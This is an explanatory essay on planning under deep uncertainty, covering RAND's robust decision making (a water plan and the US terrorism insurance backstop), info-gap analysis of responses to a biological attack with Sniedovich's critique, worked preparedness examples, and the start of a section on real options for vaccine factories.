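In 2007 the US Congress had to decide whether the federal government should keep sharing insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Members wanted to know whether the programme would save or cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on the chance of an attack much larger than those of September 2001, which nobody could reliably estimate. Researchers at RAND used robust decision making (RDM) to work out how likely a large attack would have to be before the programme became a bad deal for taxpayers, rather than trying to estimate the chance itself.

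### Running the analysis backwards

In RDM, analysts begin with a plan, often the one already under discussion, and look for the futures in which it would fail, whereas analysts usually begin with a forecast and look for the plan that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the RDM approach running the analysis "backward". The analysts still need a computer model to connect assumptions with results, but they don't have to treat any single run as a forecast.

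In a robust decision making (RDM) study, the people responsible for the decision first agree with the analysts on their goals, the possible actions and which facts are uncertain. In one example, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, planned to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but had not accounted for climate change. The agency decided to count the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

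RAND then simulated the plan in 200 futures, which differed in climate, in social and economic conditions and in how well the agency carried out its projects. The plan failed in 120 of them. The futures were a sample of possible assumptions, and nobody had said how likely each one was, so this result does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

Next, the analysts looked for what the failures had in common, a step RAND calls scenario discovery. In one common version, an algorithm starts with a box that contains every future. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. The analyst then picks a box that holds most of the failures and few of the successes, and that a manager could describe in a sentence. Managers can worry less about any input that the box doesn't limit.

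For the water plan, three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, and only in combination. The plan became too expensive if precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

The agency could now compare ways of removing this weakness. If it kept the plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if it was, the failures fell from about 120 to about 30. Adopting every proposed improvement at once would have removed almost all of them, but was the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the regular checks together with extra recycling and more storage for dry years, which left 25 failures. If that had seemed too many, it could have revised the plan and repeated the cycle.

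British electricity planners write their scenarios before the analysis, whereas RDM analysts find theirs by searching the model's runs and focus only on futures that help to separate success from failure. People still choose the range of each input, and a hazard left out of the model cannot appear in any run.

### The federal backstop

After September 2001, insurers dropped terrorism coverage for commercial property, which threatened the economies of places such as Manhattan. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), insurers must offer this coverage, and in return the government shares their losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting America* lists the main terms that Congress can adjust: the total losses required before the government pays anything, each insurer's deductible, which is based on its premiums, and the share of insured losses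 that the government pays. In 2007 the programme also had a cap of $100 billion.

*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared three options for Congress: extending the programme, letting it expire, and extending it while also requiring insurers to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

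RAND's model projected the costs to taxpayers, insurers and property owners. Its 17 uncertain inputs described the attacks, the behaviour of insurers and their customers, and how generously future Congresses would compensate victims without insurance. The researchers had little idea what Congress would do, so they let compensation range from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses. They ran the model on thousands of combinations of the inputs.

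A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why a programme that pays insurers can still save public money. Suppose the government pays insurers P after an attack. Uninsured losses are U₀ without the programme and a smaller amount, U₁, with it, because more businesses buy coverage. If Congress compensates a fraction c of uninsured losses, taxpayers pay cU₀ without the programme and P + cU₁ with it. The programme therefore saves them money when

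c > P / (U₀ − U₁)

In a hypothetical attack where the programme pays insurers $1 billion and reduces uninsured losses from $18 billion to $10 billion, it saves taxpayers money if Congress would compensate more than an eighth of uninsured losses. In a larger hypothetical attack, it pays $25 billion and reduces uninsured losses from $48 billion to $28 billion. Congress would have to compensate more than 125% of uninsured losses for the programme to save money, so it costs taxpayers money even if Congress would compensate those losses in full.

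### What RAND found

Of the 17 inputs, the fraction of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate and the likelihood of a large attack best distinguished the futures in which the programme saved taxpayers money from those in which it did not. The search also identified the threshold for a "large" attack as about $40 billion in losses, or twice those of September 2001.

RAND started with estimates of the odds of attack from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that supplies risk information to insurers, but its analysis did not need those estimates to be right. The researchers drew a chart with the likelihood of a large attack, relative to the RMS estimate, on one axis and the compensation rate on the other, and shaded the region where the programme saved money. A member of Congress who thought the RMS figure far too low could use the chart to see whether the programme saved money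 at a higher likelihood.

The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded instead that TRIA would be costly. According to Lempert and colleagues, both had assumed that Congress would give uninsured victims nothing, and almost any other assumption would have reversed their answer. Many people found this assumption unrealistic. It sets c to zero in the formula above, which means that a programme that pays insurers anything can never save money.

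Claims Journal reports in *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* that TRIA typically reduced the cost to taxpayers of conventional attacks causing less than $40 billion in losses. It also reduced the average annual cost, but only if larger attacks are assumed to be far less likely than smaller ones. That assumption is a judgement about probability, though a much weaker one than a specific figure. A later RAND study, *The Impact on Federal Spending of Allowing the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act to Expire* (LaTourrette and Clancy, 2014), found a similar threshold, estimating that the government would spend less without the programme if losses exceeded about $50 billion.

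Lempert and colleagues write that the 2007 analysis contributed significantly to the debate in Congress, which extended the programme that year. But Congress had also extended it in 2005, before the analysis, so the 2007 vote is weak evidence that the analysis changed anyone's mind.

The results for unconventional attacks were worse. Insurers rarely covered them even with TRIA in place, so the programme did little for businesses or taxpayers if one occurred. Dixon and colleagues found that simply requiring the coverage had little benefit and could have unintended effects on insurance against conventional attacks. Part of the problem was that insurers feared they might have to pay losses above the $100 billion cap. An insurer required to cover unconventional attacks would presumably charge more for its policies, and some customers would then go without any terrorism coverage.

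RAND therefore revised the plan, as the method prescribes. Its final study, *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance*, proposed reforms to go with the new requirement. Claims Journal describes the two main ones as a lower deductible and a firmer guarantee that insurers would owe nothing above the cap. Lempert called this combination "a robust strategy". It makes the risk insurable by moving more of the largest losses to the government, but it does not reduce the risk itself. In *Evaluating Alternatives for Renewing TRIA in an Uncertain World*, a January 2008 summary of the work, Dixon, Lempert and colleagues still judged that the law did not deal effectively with unconventional attacks.

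Congress extended the programme again in 2015 and 2019, and it now runs to the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to continue it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own version by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both bills would extend the programme by seven years, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). At the end of September the two chambers still had to agree on a single bill.

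### Generic and specific preparation in 99 futures

The same kind of search works on the choice between generic preparedness (G) and bets on both named dangers (AB). Let D be the damage that arrives if nobody prepares, and g the fraction of it that generic measures prevent. Until now D has been 100 and g has been 0.5. Let m be the share on the list, the fraction of the arriving damage that comes from dangers already named. The total losses are

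G: 15 + (1 − g)D

AB: 20 + (1 − 0.9m)D

AB costs 5 more than G, so it must prevent at least 5 more units of damage to be worth buying. It beats G only when 0.9mD − gD is greater than 5, or

m > (g + 5/D) / 0.9

The table gives this threshold for three values of D and three of g.

| | D = 50 | D = 100 | D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| g = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| g = 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

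With D at 100 and g at 0.5, AB is better than G only if listed hazards cause more than 61% of the damage. If some years may pass without damage, D is the average damage, so a 50% chance of losing 100 units makes D 50. The threshold then rises to two-thirds. This matches the earlier result that G becomes better than AB once the chance of an unlisted hazard exceeds one in six, which is a third of the total chance of danger. Doing nothing beats G in only one of the nine cases, where D is 50 and g is 0.2, because G then costs 15 units and prevents only 10 units of damage.

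Quadrupling the damage barely moves the threshold, while changing g moves it a long way. Scenario discovery leads to the same conclusion. Combining the nine cases with eleven values of m, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, gives 99 futures, and AB does worse than G in 57 of them. A box limited to futures with g of at least 0.5 and m of at most 0.6 contains 42 futures, and AB does worse than G in 41 of those. The box misses 16 of AB's failures, but it describes the plan's main weakness simply and without using D.

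The government might instead buy all three measures for 35. If generic measures halve whatever damage the bets leave, the total loss at D = 100 is 85 − 45m. This is lower than the loss under G when m is above 0.44 and lower than the loss under AB when m is below 0.78, so the combination is the best of the three plans between those values. A government with only 20 to spend can't afford it and still has to choose between G and AB.

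### Does counting futures hide probabilities?

RAND's researchers often present RDM as a way to explore trade-offs, and leave the choice to others. But they also recommend a standard for choosing, called robust satisficing, which means preferring plans that do well enough across a wide range of futures. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether this is a sound way to choose. They point out that experience cannot yet answer the question, because RAND developed RDM around the turn of the millennium and the long-term policies it is meant to improve have not had time to succeed or fail.

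The case for robustness begins with the danger that a plan chosen because it is best under one best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Rules based only on extreme cases are also flawed, because they ignore all the moderate ones. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the appeal of robustness depends on being able to say that a plan does well under more of the possibilities than its rivals do.

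To say that one option gives acceptable outcomes in more futures than another, the analyst has to count futures, and counting them all equally looks very much like assuming they are equally likely. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta, whose 1972 paper is a standard reference on robustness, acknowledged that their own measure gives the same ranking as assuming equal probabilities and scoring each acceptable outcome as 1 and every other outcome as 0.

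Analysts can change the recommendation by changing the list of futures, as British planners can. G beats AB in 57 of the 99 futures, so a government that counted wins would choose G. Suppose its analysts think it absurd that named dangers could account for less than half of the damage, and replace the eleven values of m with eleven between 0.5 and 1. AB then wins in 68 of the 99 futures, so the government would choose AB.

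Analysts sometimes count the sets of probabilities, rather than the futures, under which a plan has an acceptable expected result. Savage objected that weighting probabilities in this way reduces them to a single probability. Someone who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 30% chance of attack, for example, will act as if the chance were 20%.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one set of probabilities in the collection is correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that incomplete evidence may not support any single set, in which case even a perfectly rational person would keep the whole collection in mind. The proportion of the collection that favours a plan would then not be the probability of anything.

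Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it fits poorly with how RDM's developers write. They often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist but nobody has found them. The reply also fails for the more common practice of counting futures, since exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that the objection is "harder to evade" in that case.

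The objection applies less to the terrorism study than to a bare count, because the study's chart shows where the answer changes, and a reader can ignore how much of the chart is shaded. Lempert and colleagues do stress that the programme benefits taxpayers "over a very wide range of plausible assumptions", but the width of that range depends on where they ended the axes. The position of the boundary is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on that choice.

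### Why settle for good enough?

An analyst can seek a robust plan without settling for a merely satisfactory one, for example by counting how often each plan is the best available. Martin Starr proposed a similar rule in the 1960s. Simon defended satisficing because searching for the best option takes time and effort, so people sensibly stop at the first acceptable one. That reason is weak at the end of an RDM study, when the computer has already scored all the plans.

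The philosopher Michael Slote defended the bolder idea that a person may choose something good enough even when a better option is available without further sacrifice. Applied to preparedness, this could permit a ministry to buy a dominated programme. Mogensen and Thorstad avoid this problem by treating robust satisficing as a test that a plan must pass. The planner can then discard any dominated plans that remain.

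Their main defence comes from voting theory. They imagine each plausible set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter backs only its favourite plan, as in most elections. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combined policy, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter backs every plan it finds acceptable. Most supporters of one combined policy would approve of the other too, so the vote would not split.

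Vote-splitting is a danger for preparedness because officials can divide almost any plan into versions. A ministry could list AB ten times, each with a different vaccine supplier, and each version might be the best plan in only a few futures.

The defence works only if "acceptable" means the same thing whichever plans are on the list. RDM analysts usually define it by regret, which changes when someone adds a plan. In the loss table for dangers A and B, suppose a plan is acceptable in a state if its regret is no more than 50. G is then acceptable in all four states and AB in three. If a supplier offers the exclusive bet on danger A, G's regret against A rises to 60, as before, so G is acceptable in only three states and ties with AB. If "acceptable" instead means a total loss of no more than 70, G is acceptable in four states and AB in three, with or without the offer.

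RDM's developers defend regret by arguing that decision makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important to avoid results that depend on irrelevant plans. They also argue that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. It would be a catastrophe if runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, but if nobody could have prevented it, no one's regret would be large.

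It is hard to decide where to set a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling on total loss is 60 instead of 70, G passes only in a quiet year while AB still passes in three states, so the recommendation switches to AB. Mogensen and Thorstad know of no guidance from RDM's developers on how small a regret must be to count as small, and they presume that decision makers set the limit themselves. Info-gap analysis, which RAND researchers have compared with RDM on a climate problem, also depends on a requirement of this kind. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may be better than ordinary voting without being the best system, and some of its rivals need no threshold.

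### Asking whether m is above 0.61

A government can use the formula for m without counting any futures. It only has to judge whether m is above or below the threshold, which is easier than estimating m itself. If g is 0.5 and D is 100, two ministers who put m at 0.7 and 0.95 should both vote for AB, even though they disagree a good deal about the future. A study to resolve their disagreement is therefore not worth paying for.

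A precise estimate of m also matters least when m is near the threshold, where it is hardest to tell which option is better. With the same values of g and D, AB's advantage over G is 90m − 55, so a government that wrongly chooses G when m is 0.65 loses only 3.5 units. When m is far from the threshold, wrongly choosing G loses up to 35 units and wrongly choosing AB up to 55, but people are then more likely to notice which side of the threshold they are on.

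The question is no easier for ministers whose estimates fall on opposite sides, say at 0.4 and 0.8, but they at least know what they disagree about and could look for evidence. For example, they could check how much of the damage over the past ten or twenty years came from hazards listed in the government's risk registers at the start of that period. The result would be a rough guide at best, because faster scientific progress could create unlisted hazards more quickly than before or help identify them sooner.

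They also need to estimate g, because the threshold rises from 0.28 when g is 0.2 to 0.83 when g is 0.7. The formula assumes, as the loss table did, that generic measures work equally well against named and unlisted hazards. If the measures prevent half of the damage from named hazards but only a fifth of the damage from unlisted ones, the threshold for m falls from 0.61 to 0.42. A government that believed m was about 0.5 would then buy the two bets.

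## Planning the response to a biological attack: info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails, so it requires both a best estimate and a definition of failure. The RAND researchers who studied terrorism insurance also needed a definition of failure, but they did not need a best estimate of the odds of attack. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed info-gap analysis, which was one of the four methods that Britain's electricity operator shortlisted. In 2006 he and Anna Yoffe applied it to the choice of a public health response to a biological attack, a problem much closer to unknown hazards.

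### How much error a plan can survive

Info-gap analysis grew out of work on mechanical reliability, according to Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, and its simplest example still comes from engineering. *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* (Ben-Haim, 2020) begins with a beam supported at each end, carrying a load that the engineer can only estimate. The "information gap" is the difference between what the engineer knows and what they would need to know to produce a fully competent design.

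Suppose the beam is 4 metres long and breaks if the bending moment, the turning force inside it, exceeds 1,500 newton-metres. An even load of w newtons per metre produces a moment of 2w at the middle, where the beam bends most. The engineer estimates the load at 500 newtons per metre, which gives a moment of 1,000. The beam survives any load up to 750, so its robustness is 250 newtons per metre. The engineer can calculate this without estimating how likely an error of that size is or how large the error could be.

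More generally, let u be the unknown quantity and ũ the best estimate of it. The planner defines a set U(h, ũ) that contains every value of u within a distance h of the estimate. When h is zero the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. If L(q, u) is the loss from plan q and Lc is the largest loss the planner will tolerate, the robustness of the plan is

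ĥ(q, Lc) = the largest h for which L(q, u) ≤ Lc for every u in U(h, ũ)

The planner then chooses the plan with the greatest robustness. Ben-Haim, like the RAND researchers, describes this as a form of satisficing.

A stricter requirement leaves less room for error, or at least no more. If the engineer wanted the moment to stay below 1,200, the beam's robustness would fall from 250 to 100. If the limit were the predicted moment of 1,000, the robustness would be zero, because the slightest extra load would push the moment above that limit. Ben-Haim regards this as a reason not to rank plans by their predicted results. It is a reason for caution, but zero robustness does not mean that the prediction is probably wrong or that the plan is dangerous. The beam is still well short of breaking at a moment of 1,000.

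The planner also has to decide which kinds of error to include in the sets. In another version of the beam problem, the engineer knows that the load can vary along the beam only in certain wave-like patterns, and Ben-Haim shows that this knowledge substantially increases the calculated robustness. The increase comes from excluding some of the loads that might have broken the beam, which is no stronger than before.

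### Two responses to an outbreak

A government preparing for a biological attack can immunise emergency workers or the public, expand disease surveillance, restrict movement, or take extraordinary police powers. Ben-Haim (2016) writes in *Bio-Terrorism, Epidemiological Modelling and Public Policy* that policymakers need a combination of these that is effective, reliable and acceptable. Policymakers compare combinations partly with computer models of how disease spreads, but those models are unreliable for a kind of event that few people have studied. Some of the uncertainty is ordinary chance, which probabilities can describe. The rest is what Ben-Haim calls "plain old-fashioned ignorance" of how the disease would spread through a population.

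Yoffe and Ben-Haim (2006), in *An Info-Gap Approach to Policy Selection for Bio-terror Response*, focused on uncertainty about the infection rate. They set a ceiling on morbidity, the number of people who fall ill because of the attack. For each intervention, they calculated how wrong the estimated infection rate could be before morbidity exceeded the ceiling, and they ranked the interventions by this margin of error. They also proved a theorem about when changing the ceiling reverses the ranking of two interventions, and illustrated it with a numerical example.

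*Epidemiology with Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2023), a lecture on the same problem, gives an example of this kind of reversal, but with a ceiling on deaths and uncertainty about how many people are susceptible to the disease. The possible measures include mass vaccination, tracing and vaccinating contacts, quarantine, surveillance and travel restrictions. The example compares an innovative, high-tech policy with a more familiar one, without specifying which measures each contains.

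In the simplified model behind the example, everyone who catches the disease eventually recovers or dies. Estimated deaths are therefore (I₀ + g) × D, where I₀ is the number of people infected at the start, g is the number infected later and D is the fraction of infected people who die.

| | Innovative policy | Familiar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Infected at the start (I₀) | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Infected later (g) | 1,000 | 800 |
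| Fraction who die (D) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Estimated deaths | 600 | 630 |

On the best estimate, the innovative policy saves 30 lives. But if the susceptible population is larger than planners think, more people will be infected later. When the error is the same percentage throughout the epidemic, an error of h adds h × g × D deaths, which is 300h under the innovative policy and 240h under the familiar one. With a ceiling of Nc deaths and an estimate of N, the robustness of a policy is therefore

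ĥ = (Nc − N) / (g × D)

| Ceiling on deaths | Robustness of innovative policy | Robustness of familiar policy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | fails at the estimate |
| 660 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 750 | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | 100% | 112.5% |

A government whose limit is below 750 deaths should choose the innovative policy. One with a higher limit should choose the familiar policy, even though that policy has more estimated deaths. A higher limit leaves room for larger errors, and the familiar policy performs better when errors are large.

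The recommendation to choose the familiar policy is harder to defend if the ceiling is 900 deaths. The innovative policy keeps deaths below 900 for errors up to 100%, and the familiar policy does so for errors up to 112.5%, so the choice affects whether the government meets its requirement only if the error falls between those figures. The innovative policy also causes fewer deaths whenever the error is below 50%. Choosing the familiar policy makes sense if something much worse happens at 900 deaths, or if the government thinks that errors above 50% are a serious possibility. Otherwise the government accepts 30 more deaths at the best estimate because of an arbitrary ceiling.

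Ben-Haim presents the example as an "innovation dilemma", in which a new policy looks better but planners understand it less well. But the calculation applies the same percentage error to both policies, so unfamiliarity does not affect the result. The innovative policy is more sensitive to this error only because more of its infections happen later. The reversal therefore depends on which input the analyst treats as uncertain. If it were the death rate, an error would raise all deaths by the same percentage under either policy, and the innovative policy would be more robust at every ceiling it could meet.

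### Favourable surprises

Estimates can also be wrong in a helpful direction. The planner chooses a windfall, a result much better than the requirement, and calculates the smallest error in the estimate that would make it possible under the plan. Ben-Haim calls this matching measure opportuneness. A smaller value is better because the windfall then requires less luck.

Suppose the government would regard 500 deaths or fewer as a windfall. The innovative policy could achieve this if the susceptible population were a third smaller than estimated, since 600 − 300/3 = 500. The familiar policy could achieve it only if the population were 54% smaller. Deaths change more with the size of the susceptible population under the innovative policy, so they rise faster if it is larger than estimated and fall faster if it is smaller.

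A government that accepts no more than 700 deaths can therefore choose the innovative policy for both its robustness and its opportuneness, whereas one that accepts 900 has to weigh slightly greater robustness against a better chance of a windfall. Yoffe and Ben-Haim also discussed choosing interventions by opportuneness. For most preparedness decisions, robustness seems more important, because a government that hopes for 500 deaths still has to plan hospital beds for many more. Opportuneness is more useful for choosing between plans that are about equally robust.

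### Is info-gap analysis a form of maximin?

In the 2006 edition of a book on the method, Ben-Haim described it as "radically different from all current theories" of decision under uncertainty. At the end of that year, Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, began a campaign to stop its spread among Australian researchers. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it a "voodoo decision theory". His criticism rests on two mathematical objections.

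Info-gap analysis is a special case of maximin, the oldest of the worst-case rules. Sniedovich (2007) proves this in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* by changing what the planner chooses and maximises. In the proof, the planner picks both a policy and a percentage error. The planner scores that percentage if the policy meets the requirement for every error up to it, and zero otherwise.

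With a ceiling of 900 deaths, a planner who picks the innovative policy and an error of 80% scores 80. Picking the same policy and 110% scores zero, because deaths could reach 930. The best guaranteed score is 112.5, for the familiar policy and an error of 112.5%. This is both the maximin choice in this game and the info-gap choice. The same construction works for any info-gap problem. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, adds that the robustness calculation is equivalent to an established measure, the radius of stability.

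Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires a worst case and info-gap analysis has none, because h has no upper limit. The 2023 lecture still describes the method as "not min-max analysis". In a 2010 passage quoted in Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), Ben-Haim writes that the method lets planners select a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". He adds that info-gap analysis and maximin sometimes agree and sometimes differ.

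Maximin and info-gap analysis can favour different policies. If a planner is sure that the error is at most 30% and applies maximin to deaths, she chooses the innovative policy, which causes at most 690 deaths, compared with 702 for the familiar one. With info-gap analysis and a ceiling of 800 deaths, she chooses the familiar policy, because it stays within the ceiling for errors of up to 71%, compared with 67% for the innovative one. This does not refute the theorem, because Sniedovich applies maximin to the score in the game, not to deaths. In another rejoinder, *When the Info-Gap Spin Goes Marching in!*, Sniedovich complains that Ben-Haim avoids the simple question of how the two mathematical models are related.

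Sniedovich is right about that relation, and the theorem refutes the claim that the method is radically new. The lack of a largest h does little to support Ben-Haim's position, since the planner still has to find the worst case at each value of h. But the theorem does not show that the method leads to bad decisions. Minimax regret is also a worst-case rule, applied to a different score, and people judge it by whether regret is worth measuring.

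Ben-Haim's reply does identify a practical difference. Ordinary maximin requires a planner to specify how wrong the model could be, whereas info-gap analysis requires the worst result the planner would tolerate. For these two policies the questions are equivalent, because the ranking changes at an error of 50%, which corresponds to a ceiling of 750 deaths. Ministers may find the second question easier to answer, though few would want to announce the number.

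Other statisticians have joined the dispute. David Fox, who had published papers using the method, wrote to Andrew Gelman that he increasingly suspected it was a version of Bayesian analysis that assumed almost nothing about the probabilities. Gelman responded with a blog post, *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, in which he admitted he had not studied the method closely and saw little point in its complicated mathematics. Sniedovich replied below the post that Fox's suspicion was also wrong, since maximin can pick plans that would not be best under any single set of probabilities.

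### Staying close to a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. The robustness calculation works outwards from the estimate to the first error that makes the plan fail, and nothing beyond that point affects the result. Sniedovich proves that a plan's robustness doesn't depend on how large the full range of possibilities is, provided the range extends at least slightly past the first failure. If planners discovered that the susceptible population could be ten times their estimate instead of three times, neither policy's robustness would change.

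This defect matters more when the estimate is poor. Ben-Haim recommends the method for cases in which the best models and data are highly uncertain, and in those cases the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich sees no reason to expect that a plan that works near a poor estimate will also work near the true value.

In Sniedovich's illustration, an investor divides a sum between two securities and wants a future value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the investor estimates the securities' future values at 16 and 14, the info-gap choice is to put 60% in the first. If both estimates are 20, the choice is an even split, with almost twice the robustness. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the first security's share rises from zero to 100%. An investor who has no idea which estimates are right has no reason to trust any of these portfolios.

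Ben-Haim stresses that uncertainty is unbounded, so the sets can grow until they contain every possibility, but the calculation stops as soon as the plan fails. Drawing the whole curve of robustness against the requirement, as Ben-Haim advises, is more helpful because it shows planners how much performance they must give up to be safe against larger errors, though the curve still starts from the same estimate.

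Sniedovich allows that solid data or experience may justify an estimate, but argues that such cases do not involve severe uncertainty. This overlooks many estimates that are neither good nor wild guesses. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* (Ben-Haim, Dacso and Zetola, 2012) applies the method to tuberculosis, where models are uncertain because they rely on observations from other places and earlier times. Such observations are a flawed guide to a new population, but much better than a rumour. Planners may have nothing comparable for a pathogen that nobody has seen.

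Independent work gives the method a limited guarantee. Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust Detection of Exotic Infectious Diseases in Animal Herds*, compared info-gap analysis with Bayesian analysis and with imprecise probability, in which the planner works with a set of probability distributions. They asked how many animals customs officers should test when testing all of them is too expensive. They showed that, under fairly general conditions, every info-gap solution is "maximal" for a suitably chosen set of distributions, meaning that no other option has a better expected result under every distribution in the set.

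An info-gap planner's choice is therefore not obviously irrational. But many options may be maximal at once, and the guarantee applies to a set of distributions that the mathematician chose to fit the method. Those distributions may not describe the danger the government faces.

### Tolerating a loss of 60 or 70

The same calculation applies to generic preparedness (G) and bets on both named dangers (AB). Suppose a danger arrives that would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared country. The country loses 65 under G and 120 − 90m under AB, where m is again the share of the damage from listed dangers. Under AB, the government expects a loss of 39 if its best estimate of m is 0.9, and 102 if its best estimate is 0.2. The table shows the largest error in m that each plan can tolerate.

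| Largest tolerated loss | G | AB, with m estimated at 0.9 | AB, with m estimated at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | fails | 0.12 | fails |
| 60 | fails | 0.23 | fails |
| 70 | any error | 0.34 | fails |
| 110 | any error | 0.79 | 0.09 |

If the government will tolerate a loss of 60, AB is adequate as long as m is at least two-thirds, which leaves a margin of 0.23 below an estimate of 0.9. G fails because it always loses 65. At a tolerated loss of 70, AB's margin grows to 0.34, but G is adequate whatever m is. The government's choice therefore switches from AB to G when the tolerated loss reaches 65. If the estimate is 0.2, the choice doesn't switch, because neither plan is adequate at that estimate until the tolerated loss reaches 65, and G then ranks first until it reaches 120, when both plans are adequate whatever m is.

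A government that tolerates a loss of 70 and believes m is 0.9 chooses G, with a certain loss of 65, even though its best estimate is that AB would lose only 39. Info-gap analysis does not favor a plan for doing better than the requirement, except through the separate measure of windfalls.

As before, the government could also buy G and AB together, for a loss of 85 − 45m. At an estimate of 0.9, the combination loses 44.5. If the government tolerates a loss of 60, the combination is robust to an error of 0.34, compared with 0.23 for AB alone. If it tolerates only 45, the combination is robust to an error of 0.01, compared with 0.07 for AB alone. Adding generic measures then makes the plan less robust, even though they always reduce the damage, because their price uses up most of the margin.

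Moffitt, Stranlund and Field (2005) found a similar effect in *Inspections to Avert Terrorism*, which applies info-gap analysis to searching shipping containers for a terrorist weapon. Inspecting more containers always lowers the risk of a successful attack. But when they required a minimum expected utility and included the cost of inspections, inspecting more containers did not necessarily increase robustness.

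For the choice between G and AB, Sniedovich's objection about poor estimates is weaker than it appears from the table. Whatever the government's estimate of m, AB keeps the loss to 60 if m is in fact at least two-thirds, which G never can. If the government must keep the loss to 60 and estimates m at 0.2, both plans fail at that estimate, but only AB could succeed. If the limit is 70, G succeeds whenever AB does and in other cases too, so it is at least as likely to meet the requirement under any probabilities, including those of someone who thinks the estimate is worthless.

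A larger susceptible population worsens the outcome under both responses to a biological attack, so whichever policy is more robust at a given ceiling succeeds in every case where the other does. When this holds, the requirement determines which plan is more likely to meet it, and the estimate mainly determines whether planners think the requirement is realistic.

This protection disappears once the plans depend on different unknowns. The table assumes that g, the fraction of damage that generic measures prevent, is known to be 0.5. If 0.5 is only an estimate, G keeps the loss to 70 as long as g is at least 0.45, an error of 0.05. If the estimate of m is 0.9, AB keeps the loss to 70 despite an error of up to 0.34 in m. A government that counts errors in g and m equally would therefore choose AB at a tolerated loss of 70, instead of G as before. If the estimate of m is 0.2, it would still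 choose G, because AB's loss would exceed 70 even if that estimate were correct. The ranking at 70 now depends on the estimate of m, as Sniedovich warned.

It also depends on the assumption that an error of 0.1 is as likely in g as in m. At an estimate of 0.9 for m, AB's margin is about seven times G's, so the government should still prefer G if it thinks its errors about m tend to be more than about seven times as large as its errors about g. To decide that, it has to judge how likely it is to be wrong about how well masks and hospital beds would work against a danger nobody has described, and about what share of the damage such dangers will do.

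## Vaccine factories that can switch products: real options

In the examples so far, the government has to choose all its protection before any danger appears. It can also pay now for the ability to choose later, which economists call a real option. "Real" distinguishes it from financial options, which are rights to buy or sell shares and other securities. For example, a government with a vaccine factory that can switch products does not need to know which virus is coming, provided that scientists can design a vaccine against it and the factory can make enough in time.

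### Why waiting can be worth money

A right to decide later is valuable when spending is hard to undo and the owner expects to learn something useful before deciding. A vaccine company, for example, can delay building a factory until a trial succeeds, leave room to expand with a second production line, switch the first line to another product, or abandon the project if the disease disappears.

Suppose a factory for one vaccine costs 30 units and is useless for anything else. The virus has a 50% chance of starting to spread next year, in which case the vaccine would prevent 80 units of damage. Building now is worth 0.5 × 80 − 30 = 10 on average, so the factory passes a conventional appraisal. But if the government waits a year and builds only if the virus spreads, it gains 0.5 × (80 − 30) = 25 on average. Waiting is worth 15 more because half the time the government avoids spending 30 on a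 useless building.

This assumes the delay does no harm. If starting a year late adds d units of damage, waiting is worth 0.5 × (50 − d), and building now is better once d exceeds 30.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, set out the general principle that a planner who compares average costs and benefits as if she would never learn more approves too many irreversible projects. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it would become clearer later. The planner makes this mistake even if she doesn't mind risk, because she ignores what she could do with the new information. Economists call the benefit of flexibility that she leaves out "quasi-option value".

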